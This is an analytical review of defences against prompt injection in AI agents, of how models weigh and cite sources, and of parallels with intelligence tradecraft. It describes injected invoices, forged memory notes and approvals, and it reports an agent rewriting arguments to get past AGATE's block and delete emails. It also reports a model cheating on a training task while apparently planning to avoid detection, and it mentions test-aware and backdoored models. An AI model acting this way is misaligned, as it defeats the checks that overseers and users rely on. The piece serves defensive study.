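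Ma and colleagues found that these open-ended requests are also the most dangerous. They compared requests that gave the action and all its details, requests that gave the action but left details such as the amount to a document, and requests that left even the action to the document. Attacks succeeded much more often in the last group. This is a problem for designers because people use agents largely to avoid spelling out every detail.

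A conditional request reduces the risk. The owner could ask the agent to pay the invoice if it matches the purchase order and otherwise leave it for her. CaMeL's planner can write that condition into its program before it sees the invoice. The thief can then influence which of the two outcomes happens, but he can't add a third. Conditional requests work well for routine jobs with few possible outcomes. For a request such as "deal with my inbox", the owner would have to foresee nearly everything a sender might reasonably ask for.

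### Building origin into the model

Zhang, Huang and Gu's design, Provenance-Aware Transformers, puts the labels inside the model. The application gives each token a ring number: 0 for the operator's instructions, 1 for the model's own earlier output, 2 for the user and other permitted content, and 3 for untrusted material. The model adds a learned vector for the ring to each token's usual representation, so the same sentence is represented differently depending on its source.

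The main change is to attention, the step in which a model computes how much each token should draw on each earlier one. A standard model computes a score from the two tokens' content. The new design adds a term that depends only on their rings:

*score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ ÷ √d + B(ring of i, ring of j)*

Here *qᵢ* and *kⱼ* are lists of numbers that represent the two tokens, and *d* is the length of each list. *B* starts at zero for most pairs of rings, but at a large negative number, −δ, when a token in ring 1 or 2 draws on one in ring 3. The model turns scores into weights with an exponential function, so adding −δ to the score multiplies the untrusted token's weight, relative to the others, by *e*^(−δ). If δ were 10, this relative weight would fall to about 1/22,000 of its original value.

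The team added these parts to four open models of up to 8 billion parameters and trained them in two stages, first on ordinary tasks with ring numbers and then on examples with injections. On three test sets unlike the training data, at most 0.05% of attacks succeeded. The team also let attackers adapt, which few of the other tests here did. Two methods used full access to the Llama model's weights to search for text that would get past the defence. They succeeded about half the time against the original model and less than 2% of the time against the modified one. Against a model with the same injection training but no rings, they succeeded 3% and 20% of the time, so the rings added protection beyond the training.

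However, the labels in at least some of these tests were more precise than a real application could supply. In the injection examples for training and for one of the test sets, the team inserted a malicious sentence into a document and put only that sentence in ring 3, leaving the rest in ring 2. The accounts software could identify an email as external, but not which of its sentences was malicious, so it would have to put the whole invoice in ring 3. The design suppresses legitimate ring 3 content as strongly as injections, so the agent might have trouble reading the amount. Zhang, Huang and Gu acknowledge this limit and suggest finer rings or a separate detector.

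Their check on usefulness used general prompts instead of tasks that depend on outside documents, so it doesn't measure that drawback. A judging model compared the altered models' answers with the originals', and a score of 50% meant equal quality. The altered Llama model scored 49%, Qwen 61% and Mistral 43%. The design has no published AgentDojo result, so its effect on an agent that uses tools is unknown.

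### AGATE: approval for the exact action

*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and checks each proposed tool call in the surrounding software. It distinguishes who authorised the action from where the data in it came from. For example, an agent may be allowed to read a password without being allowed to send it to someone.

Authorisation comes from the operator's settings or from a real approval in the host software. An approval covers one exact set of arguments, so if the recipient of a payment changes after the owner approves it, the agent needs a new approval. By default, an approval lasts for 30 minutes and three uses. Text can't create an approval. In one test, an attacker's note in the agent's memory file claimed that the user had given standing permission for refunds. With no tools approved in advance, AGATE refused the refund request. If the operator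 had approved the refund tool for general use, this check would have let the request through, and only the check on data could have stopped it.

AGATE checks data by storing short fragments of text that the agent reads and looking for them in later calls. This works with existing agents but is sensitive to wording. In another test, a forged approval told the agent that it could permanently delete emails. AGATE blocked a call because of where its data came from, but the agent then rewrote the arguments and successfully called the simulated deletion tool. The agent got past the defence while trying to finish the job, without the attacker having adapted to it.

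Matching also blocks legitimate work, since many ordinary tasks consist of copying text from one place to another. For example, an agent that puts a supplier's invoice number in a payment reference is copying untrusted text into an outgoing call. AGATE refused eight calls across six of eleven harmless file-processing scenarios. Five of the refusals blocked legitimate reuse, two were caused by file names that happened to match, and one correctly applied the configured rule. A less sensitive check would reduce these refusals, but rewritten text would evade it more easily. CaMeL and FIDES avoid this trade-off by tracking variables instead of comparing text, though their labels still depend on what the planning model has read.

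The evidence on how well AGATE stops attacks is limited. Zhang and colleagues tested it in twelve business scenarios on two platforms, using the model GLM-5.3-Flash on both. On the platform where AGATE could block calls, the agent made the targeted call in two scenarios, and one of those calls turned out to be legitimate. On the other platform, where AGATE could only record what it found, the agent made the call in all twelve. The platforms differ in other ways, so AGATE may not account for the whole gap. Zhang and colleagues did not test attackers who knew the rules and adapted to them, or measure how many harmless tasks failed because of a refusal.

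### Learning what an authorised action looks like

PROVISO replaces fixed rules with a small trained network. The network receives the trusted material, the outside material, the agent's proposed action and an alternative, each marked with its role, and estimates which action would turn out better. In the invoice example, the alternative to paying the thief could be to refuse or to pay the right account, whereas a filter that can only block would leave the bill unpaid.

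Yan and colleagues tested PROVISO in AgentDojo with Google's Gemma 4 31B. Attacks succeeded 0.28% of the time, and the agent completed 85% of tasks under attack and 88% without attacks. With two earlier defences, about as few attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only about 81% of tasks under attack. Yan and colleagues did not compare PROVISO with CaMeL or FIDES, or test it against attacks adapted to it.

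In AgentDojo, PROVISO ran both courses of action in a copy of the simulated world before choosing one. A firm can test a spreadsheet edit this way, but not a bank transfer. The outside material also reached the network as part of those trial runs, without a separate label, so the AgentDojo score is only partial evidence that the benefit came from marking text by origin. A smaller experiment on payments gives more direct evidence. The user authorised an invoice, and in a quarter of cases the notes the agent read disagreed with it. Unsafe transfers stayed below 0.4%. However, the network needs labelled examples from each setting, and Yan and colleagues did not study whether a network trained on one kind of task would work on another.

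Checking where information came from can also help with an agent's honest mistakes. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to request $30 from Daniel, but the agent sends him $30 instead. The paper's tool, ProvenanceGuard, uses a language model to check each proposed action in three stages. The stages check whether the chosen tool suits the task, whether each detail traces back to something in the context, and whether the request leaves only one reasonable action.

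ProvenanceGuard was tested with 11 models on recorded runs from two benchmarks. In Agent-SafetyBench, where most of the bad runs involved vague requests, it missed 2% of them, while a model that judged each action in one step missed 44%. In WorkBench, which has a broader mix of errors, ProvenanceGuard missed 19% and the one-step model missed 32%. ProvenanceGuard also interrupted fewer of the successful WorkBench runs, 13% compared with 31%. It interrupted more of the correct Agent-SafetyBench runs, 14.5% compared with 10.9%, but 34 runs are too few to establish a difference. Because the runs were recordings, the experiment doesn't show how many tasks an agent would finish with ProvenanceGuard in place.

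ProvenanceGuard isn't designed to stop attackers. It counts a detail as supported if it traces back to the user's request or to an earlier tool result. In the invoice example, the thief's account number came from an email that a tool retrieved, so it counts as supported. The third stage might detect that the agent could pay either of two accounts and prompt the owner to choose. But a trace only establishes that the number has a source, so the firm also needs a rule about which sources may supply account numbers.

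### Real accounts and false facts

All these designs start by trusting some source, so a thief who controls that source can direct the agent. If he breaks into the supplier's mailbox, his email will come from the supplier's account and every label on it will be correct. A policy that lets the supplier change its bank details by email will then accept his new account number. If he logs in as the owner, CaMeL will write a plan for his request, and FIDES will label the request trusted because Costa and colleagues assume that user messages are trustworthy.

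If one person sets an agent's rules and another gives it orders, misuse or a stolen login does less damage. AGATE covers misuse by a user, provided that someone else is the operator and decides which tools and amounts the user may approve. In a one-person firm, one stolen login may give the thief both roles. A payment limit still reduces the loss, and calling a known number helps because the call doesn't pass through the stolen account. But the limit has to cover all payments together. AGATE's limits apply to each approval separately, so several approvals can add up to more than the operator intended.

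An attacker may not need to give the agent any instructions. Suppose the real supplier delivers only 50 of the 100 chairs the firm ordered but bills it for all 100. The invoice contains no instruction to the agent, the money would go to the account on file, and the amount matches the purchase order. The first call in the table therefore goes through, and the firm pays for 50 chairs it never received. The untrusted label on the amount is a good reason to compare it with the delivery note before paying, but that check is only reliable if someone has counted the chairs.

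## Whether a model uses its sources and reports them faithfully

A payment policy works because ordinary software enforces it by blocking tool calls, but there is no call to block when the firm's owner only asks whether the supplier is still in business. The agent reads its search results, along with any notes on where each came from, and writes an answer. The principle's fourth premise, that the reasoner will act on a source's record once it has that record, then depends entirely on the model. The owner needs to know whether a source's record changes the answer and whether the links in the answer show what it was based on.

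### Evidence with the names removed

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) describes an early experiment on what persuades a model when it knows nothing about the source. The researchers collected contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and real web pages that answered yes or no. They gave a model one page of each kind, told it to use only those pages, and counted how often its answer matched each page. Scientific references and a more confident tone had little effect or made the model slightly less likely to agree with a page. Adding a line at the top saying that the text was about the question made the model considerably more likely to agree.

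Wan and colleagues left out the pages' addresses and dates, so the models had no source to evaluate. They also asked the models to rate how convincing each passage was, and the ratings had little to do with which passages had influenced the answers. The models are now several generations old, but the mismatch is a reason to test what influences an agent by changing its inputs instead of asking it.

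### Outlets and reputations

Later experiments gave the models a source. *Whose Facts Win?* used invented newspapers, government agencies, people and social media accounts, so that the models couldn't rely on what they had learned about real ones. It presented 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts and measured how much attaching sources to both facts changed the probability of an answer. All 13 models favored a fact with a source over one without, and 11 of them ranked newspapers and government agencies above people and social media accounts. Most models seldom chose the option "Can't be answered", although nothing in the material settled the conflict.

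The names of real outlets also affect which sources models choose. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on pairs of stories that had the same meaning but carried different outlets' names. The larger models had strong preferences, which were similar across models from different companies. A second test used articles on 3,855 news events, with one article per event from each of a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed which articles the models chose. The models still chose right-leaning stories when these carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Telling the models not to favour any outlet did little to reduce the preference and sometimes strengthened it.

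Some of these preferences are sensible. When choosing papers for a seminar, models picked the one labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time if the subject was health and 19% if it was computer vision. But such a preference is a reliability grade that no one assigned and the firm can't look up. The model also bases it on a name it hasn't authenticated. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its full name but only 53% under its account name on X, and Khan and colleagues warn that forgers could exploit this uneven recognition.

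A false label can also affect how a model judges work. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), model judges gave the same selections an average score of about 4.9 when they were labeled as the judge's own and 4.5 when they were labeled as another author's. The actual author had almost no effect on the scores.

### Explicit track records

In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) come closest to testing a reliability grade. They wrote scenarios in which two sources disagree about which of two states is true. One source had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. They then swapped the two records, changed nothing else, and measured how often the model switched its choice to match the source that now had the better record.

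Zhang and colleagues set no correct answer for these choices, but likelihood ratios suggest one. With two possible states, a report from a source that is right half the time has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it favours neither state. The other source's ratio is 7/8 ÷ 1/8, or 7. Eight reports are a small sample, but the source with the better record is still more likely to be right. If nothing else favours either state, swapping the records should therefore reverse the choice every time, an effect of 100 percentage points.

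| Model | Correctly named the source with the better record | Effect of swapping the records, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 |

All six models could identify the better source when asked, but two of them hardly used that knowledge. A model that fails to use one kind of record may still use others. In a related test, GPT-5.4's choices shifted by 70 points depending on whether reports came from separate original records or a shared one. GPT-6 Sol's choices shifted by less than one point in that test, but by 42 points when the same comparison was arranged differently. A firm that has tested its agent on track records therefore still needs to test it on copied reports.

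The way software presents a record can greatly affect how much a model uses it. Zhang and colleagues restated the relevant facts for three Qwen models, and the effect of swapping the records rose from 1 point to 26 in Qwen3.5-27B and from 5 to 14 in Qwen3.6-27B. Arranging the same facts as a ledger made little further difference, but adding a general rule for weighing evidence to the ledger raised the effect to about 65 points in both 27B models. In the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the effect stayed below 1 point throughout.

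An explicit grade can therefore change a model's answer, but some models also need a rule for using the grade, and even that may not be enough. The scenarios were artificial, and the three models came from one family. Developers can also build source weighting into the system. *AuthorityBench* (2026) describes one approach that trains models on credibility labels and others that give less weight to sources with poor scores.

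### Reasoning that finds a fault and ignores it

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, found a similar gap when the flaw was in the evidence itself. They gave six models a workplace message thread in which four sources estimated the same quantity. In one version, a lone dissenter supported a customer-retention figure of 49% with a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide. With a sample of 2,400, the example Pradhan and Goley give, the interval should be about 4 points wide.

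When they showed the models this kind of claim alone and asked for a statistical review, all six nearly always found the flaw. In the thread, the flaw hardly reduced the dissenter's influence. Pradhan and Goley measured that influence as

*reliance = (model's estimate − average of the others) ÷ (dissenter's figure − average of the others)*,

so 0 means that the model followed the others and 1 that it followed the dissenter. In one run the others averaged about 82%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in its reasoning that the interval looked unrealistically precise, and then settled on an estimate of 52–55%, a reliance of between 0.82 and 0.91. Across the models and scenarios, adding impossible statistics to a plausible method gained the dissenter about 74% as much extra influence as adding valid ones.

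Sonnet's written reasoning at least mentioned the problem, which was unusual. In the retention scenario, Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning included doubts about the impossible figure in 15% of runs, and the model still endorsed the source in 65% of those runs. In the other two scenarios, such doubts appeared in less than 2% of runs. A reader who relied on the reasoning would usually see no sign of the flaw, and even a stated doubt would be a poor guide to the model's conclusion. Pradhan and Goley couldn't include GPT-5.4 in this comparison because its service doesn't expose the raw reasoning.

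Pradhan and Goley also tried a checklist that named the exact statistical tests to run. It cut Opus's reliance on the impossible figures from 0.67 to 0.28 and on valid ones from 0.68 to 0.50. They call this blanket scepticism because reliance on the valid figures fell too. The term seems a little too strong for Opus, whose reliance on the impossible figures fell about twice as much, but it fits the overall results better. With the same checklist, Qwen 32B relied more on both kinds of figure.

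### Support and cause

Readers tend to assume that a linked page supports the sentence beside it, and that the model got the sentence from that page. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the page supports the sentence, and faithful if the model also drew the sentence from the page. Suppose the model learned in training that the supplier was founded in 1987. It writes the date from memory, finds a retrieved page with the same date, and links to it. The citation is correct but not faithful, because the model didn't use the page to produce the answer. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation.

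A correct link is enough for an owner who only wants the founding date, because she can read the page and judge it. Faithfulness matters to anyone who wants to know why the agent acted as it did, or what it would have written if the page had been forged.

Many AI-written reports fail even the first condition. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied three "deep research" systems, in which several agents search and take notes and an orchestrator assembles the final report. They compared sampled sentences with the inputs of the agent that wrote them. Components that condensed one document at a time made mistakes in about 1% to 15% of sentences, while the note-taking agent in Nvidia's AI-Q system made mistakes in 71%.

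The orchestrator introduced 85% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were statements that its inputs didn't support. In the rest, the inputs contained the information, but the orchestrator had used an uncited note or dropped some or all of the links. Hirsch and colleagues told the orchestrator to avoid uncited material and gave it the original snippets instead of notes, which raised the share of properly supported claims by 5%. This remedy is similar to ICD 206's rule to cite the most original source. The error rates are approximate because a language model did the grading, and it matched the human verdict on 76% of a sample.

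### Testing whether a link is faithful

Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalisation in Command R+, a Cohere model trained to give cited answers. They had it answer questions from retrieved documents, then copied a few words from its answer into a different document and asked again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when they had chosen that document at random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

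The last figure lacks a control, since the model may well cite a document it has already cited again without any planted words. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test with a control on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. The model cited the already-cited documents every time without planted words, so the high rate after planting was not evidence of post-rationalisation. For relevant but uncited documents, where the control rate was essentially zero, planting the words changed the citation for between 2.9% and 14.8% of claims, depending on the question set. This is well below 57%, perhaps because the model, the prompt and the scoring all differed.

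In one case the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, and the model cited the summary instead. They also tested three search agents trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully, though the experiment could have missed a change smaller than about seven points.

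These tests show that models sometimes choose links by matching words, but not that the answer came from memory, because the model may have read Ledger's name in the article and then attached the wrong link. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested where the answer came from by replacing a fact, usually a date, throughout the retrieved passages. If the model then gave the false version, it had used the passages, and if it gave the original, it had used its memory.

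By this measure, 1.2% to 15.7% of the testable claims came from memory. Among five Qwen models, the rate rose with size, from 1.2% for the smallest to 13.3% for the 14-billion-parameter model. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest rate. In the four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters, at least 89% of the claims from memory still carried a link. Nobody has run this test on the much larger commercial models.

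The rate also depends on how wrong the false date is. With Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% when the team shifted the year by two to five years and 16.3% when they shifted it by more than a century. Rejecting an absurd date takes some judgment, so a higher rate isn't always worse. The best response came from the 14-billion-parameter model. In about a quarter of cases, it gave both the passage's date and the one it had learned in training, and flagged that the source seemed wrong.

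Abbas and colleagues also tried software that checks whether a passage supports a claim. It couldn't distinguish which claims came from the model's memory, scoring 0.53 on the linked passages with Qwen2.5-7B, where guessing scores 0.5. They argue that such checks are bound to fail because a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. That is true in ordinary use, but in this experiment the linked passages gave a different date from the answer. A good checker should have detected the mismatch, so the result partly reflects a weak checker.

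### Facts that come from training

A fact that a model learned in training has no link to its source, because training blends the influence of millions of documents in the same weights. If the owner asks where the founding date came from, the model produces a plausible reference the same way it produced the date.

Training-data attribution tries to find the source of a model's output from outside the model. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches trillions of tokens of training text for the longest passages that match the output word for word, then ranks the documents that contain them. It uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the training text in alphabetical order of the words that follow. A program can search this list by halving it repeatedly, so a trillion positions take about 40 steps.

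The search takes little computation, but it requires the complete training text and an index of it, so a firm that rents a closed model can't run it. A match shows that the words were in the training data, but not that the model learned the fact from that document, since thousands of others may state it differently. The method can also miss a source whose wording has changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables. On longer snippets, OLMoTrace scored about 30 to 45 points lower than another method on a measure of ranking the true source first.

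Influence estimates address the causal question of how the answer would have changed if one document had been missing from training. The direct way to find out is to retrain the model without it, but a separate retraining for each of a billion documents is out of the question. A common approximation is

*influence of document d on answer a ≈ ∇log P(a)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇log P(d)*.

Here ∇log P(a) is the direction in which a small change to the weights would make the answer more likely, and ∇log P(d) is the same for the document. The matrix *H* describes how the training error curves around the final weights. A positive result means learning the document probably made the answer more likely.

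This is closer to what an auditor wants than a text match, but it is only an estimate, and it takes a lot of computation. For a model with a billion weights, *H* has a billion billion entries, so researchers have to simplify it. They also need the weights and the training text, and have to compute a direction for every document they consider. Repetition is a problem here too. If a thousand pages give the founding date, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, even though the model learned the date from those pages.

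### An answer with three correct links

Retrieved documents are easier to test, because an auditor can remove one and run the model again. *AttriBoT* (2024) defines the leave-one-out score of document *i* as

*score(i) = log P(answer | all documents) − log P(answer | all documents except i)*.

With *n* documents this takes *n* + 1 runs of the model.

Suppose the owner asks whether the supplier is still trading. The agent retrieves five documents and answers yes, with links to the supplier's website, a trade directory and a recent interview. All three links are correct, since each page describes the supplier as trading. The answer doesn't link to the other two documents, which are a newsletter's report that the supplier has gone into administration and an anonymous post claiming that the newsletter confused two companies.

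As a simplification, suppose the model adds up points and answers yes if the total is above zero. Each linked page adds 1. The newsletter subtracts 4, or only 1 if the model has also read the anonymous post.

| Documents given to the model | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 3 − 1 = 2 | Still trading |
| All except the website | 2 − 1 = 1 | Still trading |
| All except the anonymous post | 3 − 4 = −1 | No longer trading |
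| Only the newsletter and the post | 0 − 1 = −1 | No longer trading |

Removing the website, the directory or the interview alone does not change the answer, but the last row shows that the three pages mattered together. An auditor who removed them only one at a time might wrongly conclude that the links had no effect on the answer. The answer also depended on an anonymous post that the owner never saw. Someone who checked every link would have found three genuine pages and no reason for concern.

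An auditor can be sure of finding such combinations only by trying every subset of the documents. Five documents have 32 subsets and twenty have more than a million. Automatic shortcuts can also mislead. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) extends leave-one-out scores to label what came from the retrieved text and what came from the model's weights. If no single removal makes the answer less likely, the rule attributes everything to the weights, even if the answer came from three identical pages and any two would have been enough to produce it.

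Altering documents can reveal more than removing them. If the auditor changes all three linked pages to say that the supplier has closed, and the model then answers that it has closed, the model must have used those pages. Abbas and colleagues found that scores based on removing one passage were only modestly better than guessing (0.54 to 0.67) at distinguishing memory from retrieved text. They suggest this is because a model can often reach the same answer from the remaining passages or from memory.

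### What an auditor can do with a complete log

If the accounts software logged every document that reached the model, with its hash, its signer and the time, the log in the example would correctly list all five documents and record that the post's author is unknown. That would narrow the search, but the auditor would still have to find out which of the five affected the answer.

This affects how the firm should handle a recall. If the post turns out to be a competitor's invention, a search for answers that link to it will find none. The auditor has to find every answer whose input contained the post and treat each one as suspect until a test or an independent check clears it. There may be many, for the same reason that untrusted labels spread so quickly through an agent's work.

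To repeat a run, the auditor also needs the exact text, the instructions, the model version and the order of the documents. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, reversing the order of the reports shifted Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 44 points. If the model picks its words with some randomness, the auditor has to run each test several times, because a single changed answer could be due to chance. If the provider has withdrawn the model, the auditor can't repeat the run.

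A log of retrieved documents doesn't record what the model learned in training. An auditor can look for the influence of training by removing all five documents and asking again. If the model still answers that the supplier is trading, it may have answered from memory the first time. But Abbas and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B followed the altered passage for 191 of 220 claims that it could also produce without documents, so a model's ability to answer without documents is weak evidence that it answered from memory when it had them.

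## How far the comparison with intelligence analysis holds

Much of the advice about AI and its sources borrows from intelligence work and relies on an argument from analogy. Analysts and AI systems both judge by reports of events they can't observe, and both have to deal with people who want to deceive them. Sourcing discipline (grading, citing and vetting sources) helps analysts, so it should help AI systems too.

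AI systems and intelligence services are closely similar in how they learn about the world. *ai and expertise*, a 2026 article in the CIA's journal by a counterintelligence analyst under the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as a delegation. Decision-makers rely on a service to observe and interpret events for them because they can't sit in on another government's deliberations. The firm's owner does much the same when she asks the accounts agent whether the supplier is still trading. The deceivers are also comparable. In *A spy's guide to fighting AI-driven propaganda and disinformation*, Vinci, a former CIA officer, likens the Pravda network, which he calls Portal Kombat, to a spy runner who cultivates chatbots instead of influential people. He recommends that ordinary readers use several sources and test them regularly.

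There is less evidence that sourcing discipline helps analysts than its long use suggests. The experiments on grading and sourcing did not compare well-sourced reports with what later happened. The main support comes from failures such as the Curveball case, where officials skipped the checks. These cases show what can go wrong without vetting, but not how often vetting succeeds.

| In intelligence work | Machine counterpart | What the counterpart leaves out |
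|---|---|---|
| Source grade, A to F | Trust label on each piece of data | Often has only two levels, and no record of how the source performed |
| Citation and source descriptor | Link to a document, and a log of the model's inputs | Whether the model used the document |
| Chain of reporting | Signed manifests and build records | Why each person believed what they passed on |
| Vetting of a source or officer | Signature check and tests before use | Anything that changes later, unless somebody repeats the tests |

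Human analysts also leave gaps in the chain of reporting. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* points out that the finished document usually leaves out the hypotheses an analyst considered and the source biases she weighed. It proposes that AI tools record each of these steps. That would help later readers, provided the record shows what the analyst did and isn't just a model's account of its own reasoning.

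### Grading and gating

An intelligence service that doubts a source can lower the source's grade and keep using its reports, while security software usually either admits an item or blocks it. This is partly because belief comes in degrees. A poor report does little harm if the analyst lets it change a probability only slightly, as it should. A firm that is 60% sure of an account number can't handle its doubt this way, because sending only 60% of the money wouldn't make the payment safe.

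Wrongly rejecting something good can also do more harm in intelligence work. A firm that rejects a sound receipt sorter can usually install another, but a service that turns away a walk-in, a stranger who turns up and offers secrets, may lose a valuable agent. Mulligan (2026), a RAND researcher and former CIA case officer (an officer who recruits and runs agents), writes in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, an article in the CIA's journal, that most walk-ins are deranged, fabricators, plants from a hostile service or otherwise unhelpful. Yet many of the most valuable agents began as walk-ins. Suppose, with invented figures, that 98 walk-ins in 100 are bad, and that the service loses 1 unit of value by meeting a bad one and gains 500 by meeting a good one. A screen that turns away 90% of the bad ones and 20% of the good ones saves 0.98 × 0.9 × 1, or about 0.9 units per visitor, but loses 0.02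 × 0.2 × 500, or 2 units, so the service does better to meet everyone.

Mulligan nevertheless suggests that an AI system handle the first contact with walk-ins, so that other staff can turn away the problem cases. He also suggests using the system's assessment to warn the officer who goes to the meeting, which would be more useful given the figures above.

Intelligence services also use gates. In The Cipher Brief's *If You Can Run a Spy, You Can Run AI*, three former intelligence officers explain that a case officer drops a source whose reliability falls below a threshold, who may be compromised, or who costs more than the reporting is worth. Some security designs use grades, such as PROVISO, which estimates which of two actions would turn out better. The choice between gates and grades depends more on what the reader has to decide than on the field. The accounts agent, for example, needs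 grades for the newsletters it reads and gates for the payments it makes.

### Questioning a source

A case officer can ask a source how he knows something, ask again a week later and notice a change in the source's manner. But a signature check returns the same result whether the signer acted willingly or under duress. The closest equivalent to a signature in espionage is the dead drop, in which an agent leaves material in a hidden place for the officer to collect. According to Mulligan, a properly executed drop gives the officer confidence that the material came from his agent, though the agent may still be lying or mistaken.

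The difference is smaller for analysts, who mostly read what others have written. American analysts relied on Curveball for years without meeting him. A source's manner can also be poor evidence of honesty. Mulligan cites a model that distinguished liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy in a laboratory, and expects it to do worse in the field. Even at 98%, if only 2% of agents were fabricators, half of the agents it flagged would be honest.

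A language model, unlike a document, can answer questions, and the three former officers propose handling it as if it were a human source. They would choose a model for its record on the particular task, then ask it for its assumptions and the best argument against its answer. After each use, someone would record the question, the exact prompt, the output, which parts had support, what people concluded and did, and whether the answer proved correct. The officers write that organisations skip that last step most often, though nobody can assess the source's reliability without it.

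Two of the three former officers once ran sources whose reports checked out for months. The sources had learned what their officers wanted to hear and were filling gaps with plausible inference. The former officers see the same danger in sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users. If the accounts agent agrees whenever the owner suggests that the supplier has failed, its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1, however fluent its explanation.

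Follow-up questions are less reliable with a model than with a human witness, who can compare the question with a memory of the event. When asked to explain an answer, a model can produce a sensible reason that played no part in producing it. The record of outcomes is therefore the most useful part of the proposal, because it doesn't depend on the model's self-reports.

### Informing a reader and binding a reasoner

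A source descriptor gives a person information and leaves the decision to her. An AI agent that can move money may ignore a warning, so it also needs a rule that ordinary software enforces, as in CaMeL and FIDES.

When the model only drafts a report, a human reader sees the warning only if the draft includes it. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), also in the CIA's journal, warns that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight. Ellison (2026), in *Understanding AI-Enabled Outputs*, an essay that has not been peer reviewed, adds that familiarity with such outputs can make readers less critical of them. Mulligan reaches a related conclusion about messages tailored to one person. If a message would have seemed convincing whether or not it was true, the reader should change her mind less in response.

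People can disregard warnings too, as analysts did with Curveball, so they differ from machines only in degree. Software can at least make sure the warning reaches them. The accounts software could copy each newsletter's grade directly from the firm's records and print it beside the agent's answer, so that the model cannot drop or soften it.

### Cheap attacks and cheap tests

An attacker can try to deceive an AI system repeatedly. If each malicious email has a 1% chance of working and the attempts are independent, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of 300 will succeed. A double agent can't make 300 attempts, because a single failure may expose him. If the firm's AI agent runs on a model that anyone can download, the attacker can also test emails on a private copy first.

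AI is also making it easier to deceive human officers. Mulligan describes how an agent could give a model on his own computer the names of his colleagues, the structure of his ministry and his past reports, and ask it for plausible new intelligence. He could also enter his case officer's usual questions and prepare for them. Until recently, a fabricator who wanted convincing photographs or documents needed the help of an intelligence service.

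Defenders also benefit from how easily a model can be copied and run. Graves (2026), in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, points out that an institution can pause a model, copy it and interrogate it in ways that no human officer would allow. Testers can also put a model through 3,000 separate temptations, which nobody could do with a human officer. If the trials are independent and the model never fails, the testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate on trials of that kind is below about 0.1%.

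The 0.1% figure applies only if the trials resemble the real work. Ellison notes that many intelligence questions concern events that are unprecedented or practically unique, which leaves little to build a test from. A backdoored model may also pass every trial because none of them contains its trigger. Even a rate just under 0.1% would mean about ten failures in 10,000 tasks, and an attacker will search for the tasks that fail. Copies of a model also share its faults, so a thousand copies checking each other's work give much less protection than a thousand analysts with different training.

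A model may also recognise a test. Graves describes Anthropic's Natural Language Autoencoders, a tool that partly translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. Its translations suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview believed they were in a test more often than they said so in their written answers. In one case, Mythos Preview cheated on a training task while the translation indicated that it was considering how to avoid detection. The translations may be wrong, but testers can compare them with the model's answers. Officers have no comparable way of checking what a human source is thinking.

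### Philby, Ames and Hanssen

The CIA plans to use AI to help turn reports into judgments. On 9 April 2026 its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said AI "coworkers" would help analysts draft key judgments and compare drafts with tradecraft standards. He added that the tools would not do the analysts' thinking, and that within a decade officers would manage teams of AI agents, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). The agency had run more than 300 AI projects the year before and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time.

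It's unclear how much of that report people wrote. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says there was no human involvement, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, relaying Politico, calls the report fully autonomous. The Special Competitive Studies Project, which hosted the talk, calls it "AI-assisted" in its *AI+Intelligence Summit*. These accounts all originate with Ellis, so the number that agree doesn't settle the question.

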